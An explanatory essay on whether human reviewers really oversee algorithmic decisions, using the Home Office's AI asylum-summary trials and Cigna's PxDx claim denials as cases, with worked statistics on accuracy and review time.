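Outcomes are often slow to appear. *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (2025), a randomised study, ran for several years. It found that workers and an algorithm made better decisions together than either did alone. People also disagree about what the right decision was. Two officials can read the same asylum claim and differ over whether the claimant is telling the truth, and there is no equivalent of a biopsy to settle the question.

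A harder problem is that some outcomes can be observed only after one of the possible decisions. A detained defendant can't reoffend, and someone denied a loan can't default on it.

Suppose a court releases 700 of 1,000 defendants and detains 300, and 140 of those released reoffend. A decision is right if the court releases someone who doesn't reoffend or detains someone who would have reoffended. Then 560 of the releases were right, but nobody knows how many of the 300 detentions were, so the court's accuracy could be from 56% to 86%.

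Now suppose judges who see an AI risk score decide another 1,000 cases in half the time. They release 600 people, of whom 90 reoffend. The reoffending rate among released defendants has dropped from 20% to 15%, but the judges also detained 100 more people. Their accuracy could be anywhere from 51% to 91%.

Random assignment gets round much of this. If chance decides which cases come with a score, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would reoffend if released. Call that number *R*. Then

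- Right decisions = people released + *R* − 2 × released people who reoffend

*R* is unknown, but it cancels out when researchers compare the groups. The rest of the sum is 700 − 280 = 420 without the score and 600 − 180 = 420 with it. The judges became faster and were exactly as accurate as before. Of the 100 additional people they detained, 50 would have reoffended and 50 would not. Comparing last year's cases with this year's can't establish that accuracy stayed the same, because *R* may have changed. The sum also treats a needless detention as exactly as bad as a release that leads to a new offence, and many people would reject that.

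### Asylum interviews in Britain

The Home Office, the British ministry that decides asylum claims, has tested two AI tools on its staff. One summarises the transcript of a claimant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other is a chat-based tool that finds and summarises official information about the claimant's country. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compared decision-makers who had a tool with colleagues who didn't.

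| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-makers with the tool | 60, then 45 in a second phase | 50 |
| Decision-makers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The summaries cut the time spent reviewing transcripts by 32%, which implies a drop from about 72 minutes to 49. The search tool saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while staff wrote the decision.

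These are large savings, but the evidence for them is fairly weak. Staff logged their own times and knew whether they had the tool. The Home Office chose the offices that were available, and its evaluation doesn't mention random assignment. With only 15 people in the comparison group at a time, a few slow readers could account for much of the 23 minutes.

Reviewers checked a sample of decisions and upheld a similar share with and without each tool. The Home Office concluded that the tools had not affected decision quality, but it doesn't give the sample size. Even if reviewers had checked every logged case in the summary pilot and found fault with 10% in both groups, the 95% interval for the difference would extend about 7 percentage points either side of zero. The check also shows only whether a colleague found the decision acceptable, not whether the claimant really was in danger.

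The bigger limitation is that the quality result applies only to summaries that had passed a human check. Technical specialists read every summary before decision-makers did and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Staff handled those cases in the usual way.

The evaluation doesn't report how long it takes to compare a summary with its transcript. If 9% of cases save nothing and the rest save 23 minutes each, the average saving is about 21 minutes. A specialist who spent 21 minutes on each comparison would therefore save no time on average.

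Among people who used the summaries, 23% were not fully confident in them. That figure has since appeared in ministers' answers and campaigners' briefings, but it probably comes from a survey with 26 respondents, so it would be six people. Only 42% thought the summaries contained the right amount of information. Some users said they saved little time because the summary didn't show where in the transcript each point came from.

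### After the pilot

All asylum decision-makers got the search tool in July 2025 and the summary tool in April 2026. When an MP asked about error rates that month, the minister replied with the pilot's figure of 9% (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*).

Later checks suggest that the error rate is now higher. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026), by Open Rights Group, which campaigns against the use of AI in immigration decisions, draws on ministers' letters and freedom-of-information responses. It reports that Home Office experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July, and found errors more often than in the pilot. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, gives the numbers as 45 failures among 203 summaries.

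That is 22%, with an interval of roughly 17% to 28% if the Home Office picked the summaries at random. The checkers may have been stricter than the specialists in the pilot, so the tool may not have got worse. But so few summaries are checked that nearly all the faulty ones now reach the people who decide the claims.

In a later answer, Norris said that the tool cannot decide a claim and that decision-makers must still read all the evidence. If they do, a bad summary should do little harm, because they will notice its errors when they read the transcript, but it is less clear how the tool saves 23 minutes. A summary may help people navigate a long transcript or remind them of an interview they conducted weeks ago, and users in the pilot described it as a refresher. It may also lead them to skim the transcript. The Home Office timed the review of each transcript but did not report how much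 of it people read, so we can't tell from the evaluation how much of the time saved came from skimming.

According to *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing from Open Rights Group and SOAS University of London, caseworkers don't have to check the AI's text against the original. The Home Office also doesn't tell claimants it uses the tools or show them the summaries. Claimants know their own stories best, so not showing them the summaries excludes the people most likely to notice a mistake.

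Saving time on preparation is usually safer than saving it on the decision, because the person still has to weigh the case. That holds for a tool that finds the right page, but is less certain for one that rewrites it. According to a legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group and quoted by EIN, an immigration-law information service, both tools write new text instead of simply organising the sources. If a summary leaves out a threat the claimant described, the official may weigh everything in front of them carefully and still decide wrongly.

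### Denials in 1.2 seconds

The American health insurer Cigna saved time on deciding whether to pay for treatment that patients had already had. Its PxDx system, short for "procedure to diagnosis", compares the procedure code on a bill with the diagnosis code. If the codes match, Cigna pays automatically. If they don't, a medical director, a doctor who works for Cigna, signs the denial.

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The figures came from internal company documents. Former employees said doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said signing 50 took about ten seconds.

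At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. For comparison, Cigna's dashboards in early 2022 listed four minutes for a prior authorisation (a request to approve treatment in advance), according to a later ProPublica article republished by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance. At four minutes each, the same denials would take 20,000 hours, or about two months of full-time work for 60 doctors. Some medical directors complained that four minutes was too short to do the job well.

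In this case, the speed changed Cigna's decisions. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial in the ordinary way could cost a few hundred dollars, so the company had found it cheaper to pay small claims without question. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. It estimated that it would deny 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. The saving depended on spending little time on each denial, because a doctor's review that cost even $150 would have made denying the claims more expensive than paying them.

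Cigna (2023) rejected this account and said that PxDx was neither AI nor an algorithm. In a longer reply, Cigna calls it "simple sorting technology" for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and says that medical directors do review the claims whose codes don't match. Cigna also says that the system never blocks treatment, that doctors can resubmit a bill with a corrected code, that most patients pay nothing extra after a denial, and that 94% of claims that go through PxDx are paid automatically.

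The 94% suggests that the system speeds up many payments, but it doesn't show whether the other 6% of decisions were correct. Neither ProPublica nor Cigna gives an error rate for the denials. Appeals would reveal some mistakes, but ProPublica found a company document in which Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal. On that estimate, about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials would never be appealed, so appeals wouldn't reveal any errors among them.

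One patient who did appeal was Nick van Terheyden, a doctor. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test, although the test had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and ruled that the test had been necessary. His case shows that the record contained information missing from the codes, though a single case can't establish how often PxDx is wrong.

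### What courts and legislatures require

Patients sued Cigna in California, and in March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case continue. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the system. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reading in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), saying that an algorithm that decides "so long as a medical director pushes the button" does not satisfy the plain words of the plan. The judge added that, as alleged, doctors who spend an average of 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the software.

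The ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors did, because at that stage a judge generally has to take the patients' allegations as true and ask only whether the alleged conduct would break the law. The judge also dismissed all the claims for unpaid benefits, and found no evidence that PxDx had handled the bills of three of the six patients. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an algorithm. Both sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026 and expected to argue until March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action, according to their joint filing, *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

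Several states have passed laws on human review of health insurance denials. California bans denials based solely on AI, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance claims*. In Washington State, only a licensed health professional may deny a request as medically unnecessary, and insurers must report each year on denials made with AI, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws*. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) lists human oversight of denials among the main themes of this year's legislation.

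Arizona's law avoids arguments about whether code-matching software counts as AI, because its restrictions aren't limited to AI. According to a summary by the Arizona Legislature (2025), since July 2026 a medical director must review each denial individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. That seems to rule out signing denials in batches, whether or not the software counts as AI. But the law doesn't specify how long a review must take, so an insurer's records of review times may become important evidence of whether doctors comply.

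### When is a review too short?

No single review time would suit every job. Some of the radiologists in earlier studies needed only seconds per case, but they had the image, which could show them when the software was wrong. A medical director who sees only that two codes don't match has no such evidence, so spending ten minutes on the case instead of one second would not help them decide whether to disagree.

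A reviewer therefore needs access to evidence that could change the decision, and enough time to use it. At an ordinary reading speed, a person reads about five words in 1.2 seconds. That might be enough time to confirm that a code is missing, but not to judge whether a particular patient needed a test.

How much longer the review should be depends on how many errors it catches and how serious they are. If the software is wrong in a share *e* of cases and the reviewer catches a share *d* of those errors, then

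- Review time per error corrected = time per case / (*e* × *d*)

Suppose the software is wrong in 5% of cases, and a four-minute review catches half of those errors. Professionals then spend an average of 160 minutes on review for each error they correct. That would be well worthwhile for an asylum claim, but for a $350 blood test, the doctor's time might well cost more than the test. If the reviewer catches no errors, even a short review only puts a doctor's name on the software's decision.

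An organisation can estimate *d* by planting known errors, which would also work for draft radiology reports. An insurer that did this might conclude that reviewing small claims properly is not worth the cost. It could then pay them without review, as Cigna used to. Letting the software deny them on its own would be just as quick, but Arizona law forbids that, as would a plan that promises a decision by a doctor.
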